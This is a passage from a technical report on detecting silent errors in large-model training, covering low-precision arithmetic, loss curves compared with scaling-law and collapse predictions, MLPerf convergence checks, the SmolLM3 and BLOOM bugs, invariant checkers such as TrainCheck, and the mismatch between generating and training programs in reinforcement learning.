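| Agrusa and colleagues | 8 billion | 4-bit against 16-bit | under 1.2% |
| Agrusa and colleagues | 30 billion | 4-bit against 16-bit | under 0.81% |
| Hu | 8 billion | 4-bit against 16-bit | 0.87% to 2.11% |

The figure for Nemotron 3 Ultra is not quite comparable with the others, because nobody trained a second model of that size from the start in 16 bits. Instead, at three points in the 4-bit run, the engineers took a checkpoint, switched everything to bfloat16 and trained for another 74 billion tokens. They also used these branches to investigate a second divergence, at about 16 trillion tokens, but NVIDIA never identified its cause. Switching to bfloat16 did not stop the divergence, which makes the 4-bit arithmetic a less likely cause, although earlier damage could have persisted in the weights.

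By 2026 developers were asking both whether the loss was indistinguishable from that of a more precise run and whether the extra speed was worth any difference. Hu's recipe with the 0.87% gap processed text 1.4 times as fast as bfloat16, and the one with the 2.11% gap was twice as fast. *Puro-2B* (2026) expresses the increase in loss as wasted computation. Its 8-bit training raised the loss by 0.003 to 0.004, which was equivalent to wasting 2% of the computation. The training also ran 1.36 times as fast at the largest size tested, so it was 1.34 times as fast after accounting for the waste.

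These comparisons need long training runs to be reliable. Agrusa and colleagues found that the ranking of recipes settled only well past 150 billion tokens, and weaker recipes often looked better at first. One model with every layer in 4 bits diverged only after 300 billion tokens. They conclude that short tests can expose catastrophic instability but cannot show whether a recipe will preserve accuracy. Hu found that benchmark scores ranked the recipes differently from the loss, so the choice of measure can also change which recipe is acceptable.

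### Error or design choice

Qiu and Yao found that rounding alone can make the loss explode, so it is too lenient to count a departure from the update rule as an error only when it is larger than rounding could cause. By that standard, none of these recipes would necessarily contain an error. Developers have to specify how much rounding they intended, and where.

Whether a numerical difference counts as an error can depend on the precision a team's training recipe specifies for sums. When NVIDIA's H800 GPUs multiply matrices in 8 bits, each entry of the result is a long sum of products, which the chip is commonly expected to keep in 32 bits. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, the H800 keeps only about 14. In a test with sums of 4,096 products, the largest relative error was nearly 2%, yet some frameworks left this behaviour as the default. DeepSeek instead moved the partial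 sums into 32-bit storage after every 128 products. The default behaviour is an error if the recipe calls for 32-bit sums, but not if it calls for whatever the chip does.

Imprecision can therefore be an error or a design choice, depending on what the developers declared. A 2.11% gap in the loss is an accepted tradeoff for speed if the team agreed in advance to allow up to 3%, but it means the recipe missed its specification if the team agreed to 1%. Here the tolerance determines what counts as an error, and as with any specified value, the developers have to set it before they see the result.

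Naming a format isn't always enough. NVIDIA's engineers deliberately chose a bfloat16 sum, but it prevented the two extra parts of the model from learning from their share of the gradient, which the engineers also wanted. A team that specifies bfloat16 weights and a learning rate of 0.000005 has in effect specified that most weights will not move, which it probably didn't intend. As with the entry "k3 in the loss", the problem follows from the recorded settings but is hard to see in them. The team could add a requirement about the result, for example that the stored weights must move, on average over many steps, by as much as the optimizer intended. Keeping a 32-bit copy of the weights meets this requirement, as does stochastic rounding, but storing the weights in bfloat16 and rounding every small update away does not.

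## Expected loss curves as the reference

A check on single steps can miss errors that matter only when they add up over thousands of steps, such as the biased rounding that made GPT-2's loss explode. Developers therefore also monitor the whole run, usually through its loss curve, a plot of the loss over the course of training. Plotting it takes almost no extra computation because the program already computes the loss at every step.

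To judge a run by its loss curve, developers need to know what the curve should look like. They can calculate where it should start. A language model that gives every token the same probability has a loss of log V, where V is the number of tokens in its vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, a model with random starting weights should therefore begin near 11.76. Developers have to get the rest of the expected curve from other runs.

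### Earlier runs and scaling laws

The simplest source of an expected loss curve is an earlier run of the same recipe. Wen and colleagues mention that the developers of Megatron-LM test short and resumed runs against stored reference runs, and that a companion library requires a resumed run's loss to stay within 1% of an uninterrupted run's. The run whose optimizer lost its step count would have failed that test, because its loss shifted by up to 3.7%.

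For a model larger than any before it, there is no earlier run. Developers instead train a series of small models and fit a scaling law, a formula for the final loss as a function of the computation c that goes into training. Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*, use the common form

L(c) = L₀ + a · c^(−b)

The constant L₀ is the irreducible loss, which no amount of computation removes because the data are partly unpredictable. The small runs determine L₀, a and b.

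Suppose the law fitted to small runs is L = L₀ + ac^(−b), with L₀ = 1.5, a = 1 and b = 0.1, where c is computation in multiples of the smallest run. The smallest run ends at a loss of 2.50, a run with ten times the computation at 2.29, and one with a hundred times at 2.13. For 10,000 times the computation, the law predicts 1.5 + 10,000^(−0.1) = 1.90. If the large run ends at 1.95 instead, its loss is less than 3% above the prediction, but a run that followed the law would have reached 1.95 with only 29% of the computation. A tolerance of a few percent in loss can therefore allow a run to waste most of its computation.

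### Curves that coincide after rescaling

A scaling law of this kind predicts only where a run ends. Qiu and colleagues found that the whole curve can be predictable too. They trained language-model-style networks with 10 million to 80 million weights on chess games and small images, and rescaled each loss curve as

ℓ(x) = [L(x · T) − L₀] / [L(T) − L₀]

where T is the length of the run and x is the fraction completed, so every rescaled curve ends at 1. When each model trained for about as long as was best for its size, the curves of all the sizes nearly coincided, which the researchers call collapse.

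A short calculation explains part of this. Suppose the loss of a model with p weights after t tokens is

L = L₀ + t^(−μ) + p^(−ν)

where μ and ν are positive constants. The term t^(−μ) is the cost of too little training, and p^(−ν) is the cost of too small a model. Making the best use of a fixed amount of computation means keeping the two costs in a constant ratio at the end of the run, so that T^(−μ) = r · p^(−ν). Put into the formula for ℓ, this makes p^(−ν) a common factor, which cancels:

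ℓ(x) = (r · x^(−μ) + 1) / (r + 1)

The expression no longer depends on the size of the model. With r = 1 and μ = 0.5, for example, a model of any size should be at 1.5 after a quarter of its run.

Most real runs lower the learning rate towards the end. Their curves no longer follow this formula, but the collapse becomes tighter. For up to the last half of training, the rescaled curves of networks of different sizes differed less than the unscaled curves of a single size did across seeds. Dividing a curve by its own final value removes much of the random variation that affects the whole run. In one experiment, Qiu and colleagues used the same learning rate for networks of every width, although the rate should change with width. The rescaled curves separated even at small sizes, where the final losses were nearly identical.

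These were small models. Bergsma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling with Collapse*, obtained the same effect at the chip maker Cerebras with language models of 300 million to 3.9 billion weights. They found that three things have to match across sizes: the schedule by which the learning rate changes, the number of training tokens per weight, and the quantity

τ = B / (η · λ · D)

where B is the batch size in tokens, η the learning rate, λ the weight decay and D the total number of training tokens. Roughly, τ is the fraction of the run over which the optimizer averages its updates.

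They had to adapt the rescaling to a run in progress, whose final loss nobody knows yet. They divided the curve by whatever final loss made the stretch from 25% to 50% of training fit the smallest model's curve best. (They did not subtract L₀, because dividing alone aligned the curves better.)

This method helped the team find a fault. In a run with 1.8 billion weights, the smoothed loss rose suddenly after 90% of training. The team compared the run with the curve of a 500-million-weight model and found that the trouble had begun at about 60%, when the job restarted on a different allocation of machines. Without the comparison, the team might have spent its time investigating repetition in the late training data. It then tried different batch sizes, measured how far each run strayed from the reference, and traced the problem to a routine for computing the loss that went wrong only at certain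 micro-batch sizes (a micro-batch is the portion of a batch that the program processes at once). After the team fixed the routine and restarted from before the 60% mark, the run followed the expected curve closely.

The predictions are also good enough to save computation. Bergsma and colleagues used models with 111 million weights to predict the shape of the curve for a model with 3.3 billion, which took about 1,000 times as much computation to train. They then used predicted curves to choose the weight decay from unfinished runs. They could stop runs with 1.7 billion weights after 30% of training, and runs with 3.3 billion after 10%, and still pick a setting whose final loss was negligibly worse than the best. *Abra* (2026) also reports collapse in six image-generating models, with differences between sizes no larger than the noise between seeds for most of training. It recommends collapse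 as a diagnostic.

Collapse tests only the shape of a curve, though, so it misses a fault that changes only the curve's level. If an error makes the loss 3% too high throughout training, the final loss is also 3% too high, and dividing by the final loss cancels the error exactly. Detecting such an error requires a prediction of the final loss itself, such as one from a scaling law.

A curve can depart from the common shape even when the program computes everything correctly. The curves of Meta's Llama 2 models do not coincide because Meta trained the different sizes with different values of τ and different numbers of tokens per weight. Some of Cerebras' own curves departed early because learning-rate warmup took up a different share of each run. Others departed late because the larger models improved unusually fast on their training data, while their loss on held-out data matched the team's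 projection.

### Reference convergence points in MLPerf

MLPerf Training, a benchmark of training speed, formally requires training runs to match an expected result. Competitors train the same model to the same quality on their own hardware, and the fastest wins. One task is to train Llama 3.1 8B, a language model with 8 billion weights. According to MLCommons, the consortium behind MLPerf, the run starts from random weights and ends when the loss on held-out text reaches 3.3. Competitors may adjust the batch size, learning rate and warm-up length, but their runs must agree with the reference convergence points.

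A reference convergence point records how many training samples the reference implementation needed to reach the target with particular settings. It therefore covers only the place where the loss curve crosses the target. For Llama 3.1 8B with a batch size of 32, the record contains 20 runs, with a mean of 215,040 samples and a standard deviation of about 11,977. All 20 totals are multiples of 12,288, which suggests that the program tested the model at that interval:

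| Samples needed | Number of reference runs |
|---|---|
| 196,608 | 3 |
| 208,896 | 8 |
| 221,184 | 5 |
| 233,472 | 4 |

The check is for submissions that converge too fast. Dell's *MLPerf Training introduction* explains that the reference sets a lower bound, which a valid submission must not beat. A submission that learns more slowly than the reference only lengthens its own training time. One that needs far fewer samples has probably changed the task, perhaps through a different optimizer or different data, so its time is no longer a fair measure of the hardware. The rule would also miss a bug that slows learning, which is usually the kind a developer would worry about most.

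Chance affects how fast a run converges, so MLPerf (2020) required several runs, dropped the fastest and the slowest, and averaged the rest. For Llama 3.1 8B at this batch size, the lowest average allowed is 206,333 samples. That is the limit a one-sided t-test at the 5% level gives for 18 reference runs and 8 submitted ones, which is what remains of 20 and 10 after dropping the extremes:

215,040 − 1.711 · 11,977 · √(1/18 + 1/8) ≈ 206,333

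An honest submission that matches the reference then has about a 5% chance of failing, while one that truly converges 6% faster has about an 80% chance.

In *Llama3.1-8B converges faster than the RCPs*, the GitHub user psyhtest reported a submission that averaged 180,576 samples and failed the check. That average is 16% below the reference mean, a gap of nearly seven standard errors, so luck is not a plausible explanation. psyhtest presented the failure as a general problem with the benchmark at this batch size, which would mean that correct runs beat the reference. The submission may have changed the task, or the reference may have been slower than a correct run needs to be. The check can't distinguish these cases because, like any comparison of two programs, it doesn't show which one is wrong. One setting in the reference record, a warm-up of 16,348 samples, looks like a slip for 16,384,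 but the difference is about one training step and could hardly matter.

### How many runs it takes to notice a slowdown

The same figures show how hard it is to detect a modest error from the speed of convergence. Suppose a bug makes training 3% slower, so that a run needs 6,451 more samples on average. That is about half the interval between two tests of the model. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a two-sided test at the 5% level, one needs n runs with the bug and n without it, where

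n = 2 · (1.96 + 0.84)² · (11,977 / 6,451)² ≈ 54

The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. The recorded standard deviation uses a divisor of 20, the number of runs. Using 19 instead, as statisticians usually do when estimating from a sample, raises the standard deviation to 12,288 and n to about 57. Testing only for a slowdown, rather than for a difference in either direction, lowers n from 54 to about 43.

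Other numbers of runs give the following results, if the standard deviation is known in advance:

| Runs on each side | Smallest slowdown detected with 80% probability |
|---|---|
| 1 | 22% |
| 3 | 13% |
| 10 | 7% |
| 54 | 3% |
| 487 | 1% |

A frontier developer usually has one run of its largest model and no correct run of the same size to compare it with. Even MLPerf cannot require many runs of a large model. Version 3.0 required only 3 for a large language model, compared with 40 for segmenting medical images. Dell says the required number depends on how much the results vary, what each run costs and how likely a run is to converge. MLPerf can also use tasks whose results vary little between runs. MLCommons asks that a reference implementation reach its target in a similar number of steps from many different seeds.

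The calculation is specific to this task, and a long training run may vary less or more. Each sample is 8,192 tokens long, so the average reference run used only about 1.8 billion tokens, very few for a model of this size. *Technical Dive into AMD MLPerf Training v5.1 Submission* (Arunachalam, Hodak and colleagues, 2025) points out that the benchmark represents the early part of training, when the loss falls fast before its decline slows.

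Developers can also reduce the noise by pairing runs. If two programs start from the same weights and process the same data in the same order, they share some of the random variation, and subtracting one result from the other cancels the shared part. With a correlation of 0.9 between paired runs, the number needed falls from 54 to between 5 and 6 pairs. Pairing made the faulty restart easy to detect because uninterrupted runs of that recipe differed from one another by at most 0.02%. The method works only while the runs stay similar enough to share this variation, and it still requires a program known to be correct.

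### Errors behind a normal-looking curve

Some errors take a long time to show up in the loss, even when a correct run is available for comparison. Jiang and colleagues compared the loss of a program that looked up the wrong token embeddings with that of a correct one. The gap took more than 4,000 steps, or 6 hours and 40 minutes, to reach 3%. They chose that threshold because developers typically use a few percentage points, having no guideline for how large a gap indicates a bug. TTrace, which needs only a single step, found the same bug in under a minute. Detecting the bug after 4,000 steps would still be early in a run of a million, but it would require training the correct program alongside the faulty one.

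At least 16 of Plumbline's 32 silent problems, including the swapped matrices in gpt-oss-20b, passed its checks on whole runs, but those checks don't test the value of the loss. Wen and colleagues record how each run compares with an accepted earlier one, but do not yet use the comparison to pass or fail a run. The results are therefore strong evidence that a steadily falling loss proves little, but weaker evidence against comparing the loss with an expected curve. The run with the swapped matrices began at a loss of 17.08, which anyone expecting 1.48 would have noticed at the first step. Even giving every token equal probability would have produced a lower loss, about 12.2 for this model's vocabulary of roughly 200,000 tokens.

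An expected loss curve would have been less help in detecting the loss mask that left out the token ending each reply. The loss excluded that token, so it could not show that the model had failed to learn it. Leaving out one token per reply also changes the average loss on the other tokens very little.

### Why SmolLM3 started again

Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) describes a large training run that its developers had to abandon even though the loss looked normal. The company planned to train SmolLM3, a language model with 3 billion weights, on 11 trillion tokens using 384 GPUs. For the first two days, the loss fell smoothly and the logs showed no problems. At about a trillion tokens, benchmark scores were still rising, but SmolLM3 was doing worse than SmolLM2, an older model with 1.7 billion weights, at the same point in training.

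The team had already tested nearly every change between the two models, but not tensor parallelism, which splits individual layers between GPUs. SmolLM2 fitted on one GPU, whereas SmolLM3 was split across two. The team trained a 1.7-billion-weight version of SmolLM3 with and without the split, and the split version had consistently higher loss and lower benchmark scores. This happened because both GPUs drew their random starting weights from the same seed, so the two parts of each split layer did not start independently. Adding each GPU's number to its seed fixed the bug.

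The faulty model would still have trained to the end. Hugging Face expected it to perform about as well as SmolLM2 while costing almost twice as much to train, so the team restarted from the beginning.

Hugging Face concludes that the loss curve looked fine and that the team caught the bug through benchmark scores. The curve did look fine by itself, but the loss revealed the bug once the team could compare it with an otherwise identical run without the bug. Until then, the team had lacked a reference. SmolLM2's loss was a poor substitute because the two models used different tokenizers, though their benchmark scores could still be compared. A tokenizer that cuts text into longer pieces leaves fewer but harder predictions, which raises the average loss per token without making the model worse.

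The loss curve had been more useful a few days earlier, when it became noisier after the team replaced the program that feeds data to the model. An engineer remembered an old bug, which led them to the cause. The new program read long documents straight through, so a single poor file of computer code could fill a whole batch. They shuffled the data again and the noise disappeared. The team could find this fault without knowing the right value of the loss because they knew how smooth the curve had been before.

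### When the expected curve contains the same bug

Before the main run, Hugging Face trained several 3-billion-weight models on 100 billion tokens each to test its design. These runs used the same tensor parallelism, so they had the same bug, and their results made sense. If the team had fitted an expected curve to them, the main run would probably have matched it.

A scaling law has this weakness whenever it is fitted only to runs from one pipeline. If a bug wastes the same share of computation at every size, the fitted constant a includes the bug's effect. In the earlier example, a bug that wastes half the computation changes the law from 1.5 + c^(−0.1) to 1.5 + (c/2)^(−0.1), which is 1.5 + 1.07 · c^(−0.1). The developers would fit a = 1.07, and the law would match their results extremely well at every size. They could discover the waste only by comparing their law with one from another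 pipeline that used the same data and tokenizer.

Bugs that appear only at large scale are easier to find this way, because the small runs don't have them. The Cerebras fault was one such bug, since the smaller model's run had not triggered it.

A new design has no earlier loss curves to compare against. If a carmaker invents a new kind of network for recognising pedestrians and the loss is disappointing, the cause may be a bad idea rather than an error in the implementation. The carmaker can train small versions and extrapolate from their losses, but it must assume that the design scales smoothly. It must also assume that its implementation is correct, which is what it wanted to check.

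### Errors that make the loss better

MLPerf's suspicion of fast runs applies outside competitions as well, because several kinds of error lower the loss. If held-out texts slip into the training data, the model can memorise them. Suppose the run in the scaling-law example ends with a true held-out loss of 1.95, above the predicted 1.90. If 5% of the held-out texts have leaked and the model's loss on those is only 0.95, the measured loss is

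0.95 · 1.95 + 0.05 · 0.95 = 1.90

The result now matches the prediction, and the leak has hidden a shortfall that would have taken 3.4 times the computation to make up.

A wrong loss mask can have the same effect. If a reply has 80 tokens with an average loss of 1.5, and the program also counts 20 formatting tokens that the model predicts perfectly, the average drops to 1.2 even though the model has not improved. Developers who look for bugs only when the loss is too high will miss such errors, and may adopt the faulty program because it seems to work better. A test against an expected curve should therefore be two-sided, unlike MLPerf's, so that developers investigate unexpectedly low losses as carefully as high ones.

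### What an average leaves out

The loss is an average over all the data, so even a correct loss that matches a correct prediction can hide an error that affects only a few examples. If 1% of a carmaker's images show pedestrians at night, and an error raises the loss on those images by half, the overall loss rises by only about 0.5%, assuming those images were initially no harder than the rest. That rise could easily be smaller than the variation between seeds, though the network has become markedly worse at something a safety assessor cares about. A separate loss curve for night scenes would help, but somebody has to think of each such category in advance.

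Some errors remove the relevant examples from the training data. While fine-tuning SmolLM3, Hugging Face found that its data-processing code had deleted every system message, the text that sets out how a model should behave in a conversation. The benchmark scores had not revealed this, and the team discovered it by talking to the model. A loss computed on the processed data could not have revealed it directly either, because that data no longer contained the messages.

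### Good evidence, but not a definition

Loss curves are still worth watching, because a clear departure from a well-founded expectation is good evidence of an error, though a normal curve is only weak evidence that a run is sound. Suppose, for example, that 100 of 1,000 runs contain a serious fault, and that the loss clearly departs from the expected curve in 40% of the faulty runs and 2% of the sound ones. Then 40 faulty runs and 18 sound ones depart from the curve, so a departure raises the probability of a fault from 10% to 69%. Of the 942 runs that follow the curve, 60 are faulty, so a normal curve lowers the probability only to about 6%.

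In ISO 26262 terms, an assessor could count a loss curve as one measure for detecting errors, but could hardly justify high confidence in detection with it alone. That confidence is easier to justify if the expected curve comes from an independent pipeline, if the developers have measured how much fault-free runs vary, and if they have introduced known faults to see which ones change the curve.

A scaling law is a forecast, so when a run misses it, either the run or the forecast may be wrong. Developers can turn the forecast into a requirement by specifying that the final loss must be within 1% of 1.90. A result of 1.95 is then a discrepancy with a specified value, and so an error under the IEC definition. MLPerf has done much the same with its convergence points. But an error of this kind shows only that the run missed its target. The pipeline may have carried out every step correctly, and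 the learning rate may have been too low or the target unreachable.

Engineers at Cerebras used the curve to tell when to look for a fault and whether they had removed it. The routine was wrong because it did not compute the loss its formula specified, and it would have been wrong even if the curve had never moved.

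## Rules that every correct training run should satisfy

Some facts about a correct training run are certain in advance, unlike a forecast of its loss. If eight GPUs each keep a copy of the same weight, the copies should be equal after every step. If one copy is 0.31 and another is 0.34, an engineer can tell that at least one is wrong without knowing the correct value. A rule like this is a partial specification because it excludes some results without specifying a single correct one. It also fits the IEC definition, which covers conditions as well as values.

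### Invariants and metamorphic tests

A training invariant is a rule that must hold at some point in every correct run. For example, weights the developers froze must not change, and an optimizer step must change at least some of the other weights. Argonne National Laboratory's *pretraining llms* (2026) requires data loading to produce the same batches whenever the seed, data files and mixing proportions are the same.

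A metamorphic test runs one program on two related inputs and checks how the output changes. Since sin(π − x) = sin x, a tester can check that a sine routine gives the same output at 1.3 and π − 1.3 without knowing the correct value. In training, duplicating every example in a batch should leave the average gradient unchanged. In the one-weight network, the correct program gives −5 for both batches, while the program that omits the averaging gives −10 and then −20. The tester can detect this fault without working out the gradient, but still has to know that the developers wanted an average, because a summed gradient should double.

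Another metamorphic test changes how GPUs share the work, which should affect the results only through rounding. DeepSpeed's *Fix a convergence issues in TP topology caused by incorrect grad_norm* corrects a program that failed such a test. The computed size of the gradient differed by a factor of about two depending on whether one GPU or four handled each layer. The program had applied a single rule to a group containing both split and copied weights. If it counts only one GPU's quarter of the split weights, the sum of squares falls to about a quarter, and its square root to about half.

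### How BLOOM's copies drifted apart

BLOOM-176B is a language model with 176 billion weights. BigScience, an open research project, began training it on 11 March 2022. According to Hugging Face's *The Technology Behind BLOOM Training*, the run used 384 GPUs and took about three and a half months.

The software split most layers between GPUs. Each GPU kept a full copy of the layer normalisation layers, which rescale the numbers inside the network, because these layers hold less than 1% of the weights.

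An earlier model with 104 billion weights had kept diverging in the FP16 number format, so a DeepSpeed developer wrote a new optimizer for bfloat16. Hugging Face says the optimizer was finished at the last moment. It contained a fault in gradient clipping, which shrinks the whole gradient when its length exceeds a limit. To measure the length, the program should count each copied weight only once, skipping the copies on every GPU but the first. It should include every copy when it shrinks the gradient, but the faulty code skipped the extra copies at this step.

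Suppose the gradient is twice as long as the limit allows, and its entry for one copied weight is 0.4. The first GPU halves this to 0.2, and the others keep 0.4. With plain gradient descent and a learning rate of 0.1, the copies are 0.02 apart after one step. (Adam would cancel a constant factor, but the amount of clipping varies from step to step, so the copies still separate.)

The program did not crash, and the loss looked normal, probably because the rest of the network adapted to the copies as they were. The damage appears when the program merges the pieces into a single checkpoint, which keeps only one copy. Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Training with Confidence*, reproduced the bug in a small language model. Merging raised its loss on test data by 2.74% after 2,000 steps and by 4.67% after 4,000.

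BLOOM's engineers noticed the drift after ten days, while investigating a different error. Sources differ on how long the repair took. *Training with Confidence* gives 12 days for diagnosis and repair in one place and 9 days for merging the weights and limiting the damage in another, while the slides for the conference talk give 4 days. The 4-day figure fits the dated record of a first repair. In *Sync layer norm*, the developer thomasw21 (2022) and a colleague discussed a workaround on 24 and 25 March, two weeks after training began. The workaround averaged the copies during every forward pass until the team could repair the 32-bit weights. That later repair may explain the longer figures.

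The workaround initially had its own bug. The routine that added up the copies overwrote its input, so each forward pass replaced the stored weights with the sum. A test that resumed training then stopped at a line in the optimizer that required the gradient's length to be greater than zero. After thomasw21 made the routine work on a duplicate of the weights, the test got past that line. The optimizer's requirement is a small training invariant, and it apparently exposed the bug.

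DeepSpeed's change log for the permanent fix includes the entry "Also clip all tp rank parameters", where a "tp rank" is one of the GPUs that share a layer. Rerunning BLOOM's training would have repeated the drift exactly, but comparing the GPUs' copies after each step would have revealed it at the first step with clipping.

### How TrainCheck finds rules

The rule for BLOOM is easy to state in hindsight, but a large pipeline needs many such rules, and they must match the details of the code. Jiang, Zhou and colleagues built TrainCheck to find them automatically from programs that people believe to be correct.

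TrainCheck first runs these example programs and records a trace. The trace lists the calls to library functions and the state of the model and optimizer, along with context such as the step number and each GPU's role. To save space, TrainCheck stores a hash of each array instead of its numbers.

It then looks for patterns of five kinds:

- two variables always have equal values
- one event always happens during another, such as a change in the weights during an optimizer step
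- certain functions run in a fixed order
- an argument is always the same, or always different, across calls
- a function's output has certain properties, such as a particular shape.

Few patterns hold everywhere, so TrainCheck also infers when each one applies. In a simplified version of the BLOOM case, the trace has three records. Two are for copies of the same layer-normalisation weight on two GPUs, and their hashes are equal. The third is for a split layer and has a different hash. For the rule "weights are equal", the pair of copies is a passing example, and the two pairs that include the third record are failing examples. TrainCheck lists the conditions that the passing pair meets: the same name, the same step, different GPUs, a label marking the weight as not split, and storage on a GPU. It drops the last condition because the failing pairs also meet it, and the remaining conditions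 form the rule's precondition.

A rule that compares weights across GPUs must state which layers it covers, because the parts of a split layer should start out different, while copies of an unsplit layer should stay the same. SmolLM3's training went wrong because the parts of its split layers started out the same, and BLOOM's went wrong because copies of its unsplit layers became different.

TrainCheck discards a pattern if it finds no precondition for it, but it does not discard patterns for being rare. In the traces behind the BLOOM rule, weights were unequal in 38 cases for every one in which they were equal, so a filter based on frequency would have discarded the rule.

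Finally, TrainCheck checks each rule during a new run whenever the rule's precondition holds. It learned the BLOOM rule from a run on two GPUs with a 70-million-weight model and an FP16 optimizer, and the rule also applied to the bfloat16 optimizer. In the reproduction, clipping began in the second step and TrainCheck raised an alarm in the third.

### How well the rules work

Jiang, Zhou and colleagues began by studying 88 silent errors whose causes were known. Users' code and training frameworks each caused 32% of them, mathematical routines and hardware 12% each, and compilers 8%, so checking any one component would miss most of them.

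They then reproduced 20 silent errors, six from the study and 14 new ones. TrainCheck detected 18 within one training step of the cause. Detectors that monitored the loss, accuracy and gradient size found only two, and a checker for array shapes found one. TrainCheck missed a wrong calculation of how many steps to run and a checkpoint function that corrupted its own copy of the model's state. It also found six previously unknown bugs in DeepSpeed and Accelerate, another training library. Developers have fixed three of them.

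These results depend on suitable examples. With two example programs similar to the faulty one, TrainCheck detected 82% of the errors it could find. With five tutorials chosen at random, it detected 76%. One error involved a network with parallel experts, and only one of the 15 available DeepSpeed tutorials trained such a network.

On 63 programs without known bugs, the false alarm rate stayed below 2% when the rules came from five or six example programs, and below 5% when they came from two or three. The rate appears to be a share of the rules, so even a low rate can mean many false alarms. Six programs can yield about 3,000 rules, and 2% of those would be 60 false alarms. Jiang, Zhou and colleagues therefore cut the set to 100 rules for practical use.

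People can also write the rules by hand. *torchtest2* (Gwardys, 2026) packages 18 checks that need only a model and one batch. Gwardys planted silent bugs in 191 models that were not used to develop the tool. The checks detected 78% of the bugs, while a monitor for symptoms such as exploding gradients detected 48%. The checks also reported a failure on 11 of the 191 healthy models.

One metamorphic test replaces the first example in a batch and checks that the outputs for the others stay the same. It exposed a bug in GCViT, an image model in the widely used timm library. GCViT cuts images into windows and should give each window a summary of the image it came from. For images A and B with two windows each, the windows come in the order A, A, B, B, but the code supplied the summaries in the order A, B, A, B. The model's output for one image therefore depended on which others were in the batch.

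Planted bugs may be easier to catch than real ones. These checks could detect only three of 28 reproduced PyTorch problems from a programmers' forum, and only three of the 18 errors that TrainCheck's developers published. Many of the rest involve data handling or multiple GPUs, which a test of one model on one batch doesn't cover.

Rules about copies also help to find damaged chips. *TrainSDC* (2026) compares a suspect GPU with others that hold the same weights but work on different shares of the batch. The comparison can't be exact, because the data differ. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) combines a loose rule with a strict one. A sudden jump in the size of the weight update suggests an error but doesn't prove one, so the system checks it with an exact rerun of the step.

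### When the generating and training programs disagree

In reinforcement learning for language models, the program that generates answers and the program that trains on them should assign the same probability to every token when they have the same weights. Training runs often break this rule. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (2025) notes that the two programs should be mathematically identical, but there are small numerical differences between them.

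The differences are sometimes large. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) found that the average gap in token probability was small in each batch, but the gap reached 1.0 for a few tokens. For those tokens, one program gave a probability near 1 and the other gave a probability near 0.

The mismatch biases the gradient, because the training program treats the answers as samples from its own probabilities. Suppose there are two possible tokens, both with a reward of 1, so nothing can be gained by preferring either. The training program gives each a probability of 0.5, but the generator picks them with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. If the only weight is the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, log π rises at a rate of 0.5 for the first token and falls at the same rate for the second. The correct gradient of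 the average reward is

0.5 · 0.5 − 0.5 · 0.5 = 0

but the simplest algorithm, which does not subtract the mean reward, computes

0.6 · 0.5 − 0.4 · 0.5 = 0.1

and makes the first token more likely for no reason.

The usual correction multiplies each token's contribution by the training program's probability divided by the generator's. Here the ratios are 0.5/0.6 and 0.5/0.4, and they bring the gradient back to 0. The ratio can be very large when the generator picks a token to which it assigned a very low probability, so developers often limit it. *QaRL* (2026) describes one method from 2025 that caps the ratio and another that rejects samples whose ratio is too large. A cap brings back some bias, and with a cap of 1, the gradient in the example would be 0.05 instead of 0.

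*Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the token-by-token ratio corrects the choice of the next token but not the probability of the text before it. If the programs' probabilities differ by 0.1% on each of 1,000 tokens, always in the same direction, their probabilities for the whole text differ by a factor of 1.001^1000, or about 2.7.

*On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates three sources of the mismatch, each with its own remedies:

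| Source | What goes wrong | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Weight version | The text comes from older weights than the ones in training | Synchronise the programs or limit the delay |
| Arithmetic | The programs use low precision or different routines | Use FP16, or routines whose results do not depend on the batch |
| Sampling and reporting | The generator leaves out unlikely tokens or reports altered probabilities | Report the probabilities it actually sampled from |

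The part due to arithmetic stays roughly constant during training, while the part due to old weights grows with the size of the update.

*Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* recommends removing the arithmetic mismatch rather than correcting for it. A corrected gradient still improves the model as the training program computes it, but users will get the model as the generating program computes it, and the best weights for one may not be the best for the other. FP16 reduces the mismatch because it keeps three more binary digits than bfloat16, which makes its rounding errors about an eighth as large. But it can't represent numbers above about 65,000, which is why BLOOM's developers abandoned it. *QaRL* aligns the training program's arithmetic with that of generators that use even lower precision for speed.

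Both programs can implement the same formulas and stay within a sensible rounding tolerance, so a test of either one alone would find nothing wrong. They may still be incompatible with each other.

Whether the mismatch is an error depends on what the developers specified for the pair. If their algorithm requires samples from the current model, the pipeline violates that requirement even if neither program contains a bug. If they specified an algorithm that uses somewhat old weights and corrects with a capped ratio, the same gap may be within what they allowed. I think most teams should count the arithmetic mismatch as an error above some stated size, since nobody chooses it for its own sake. A gap of 1.0 deserves investigation under either specification, because an ordinary bug could also cause it.

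### What the rules miss

A correct training run must satisfy these invariants, but a run that satisfies them can still be wrong. Plumbline found that some weights of DeepSeek-V4-Flash received eight times their proper gradient. Every GPU received the same excess, so comparing the eight copies of each weight would not have revealed the error. A pipeline that trains on wrong labels can also satisfy every rule about copies, gradients and optimizer steps.

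Adding rules lets fewer incorrect runs pass, and in principle the rules could exclude all of them. For example, every correct step satisfies the rule "The new weights equal U(w, s, B), apart from rounding", which specifies the whole intended algorithm. Practical rules are weaker because they are meant to take little compute to check and to work for many programs. Zhang and colleagues argue that silent bugs have no universal criterion of correctness, so testers have to design checks for each case. For a safety assessor, checking a rule can therefore give high confidence of detecting the errors that break it, but passing many such checks is little evidence against errors that none of them covers.

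Rules inferred from examples can also include habits that correct training does not require. In one of the six new bugs, the optimizer held an outdated set of weights, and the model did not learn. Using rules from a single example program, TrainCheck reported 100 violations, of which 52 pointed to the real problem. Another 26 were reported because the program never used ReLU, which its network did not need, and 7 concerned particular numbers in the example, such as a dropout rate of 0.5. Developers could dismiss these quickly. A bug that all the examples share is more dangerous, because it can become part of a rule that a correct program would then violate. Wen and colleagues add that examples may run the same new model code as the program under test, so they can share its faults.

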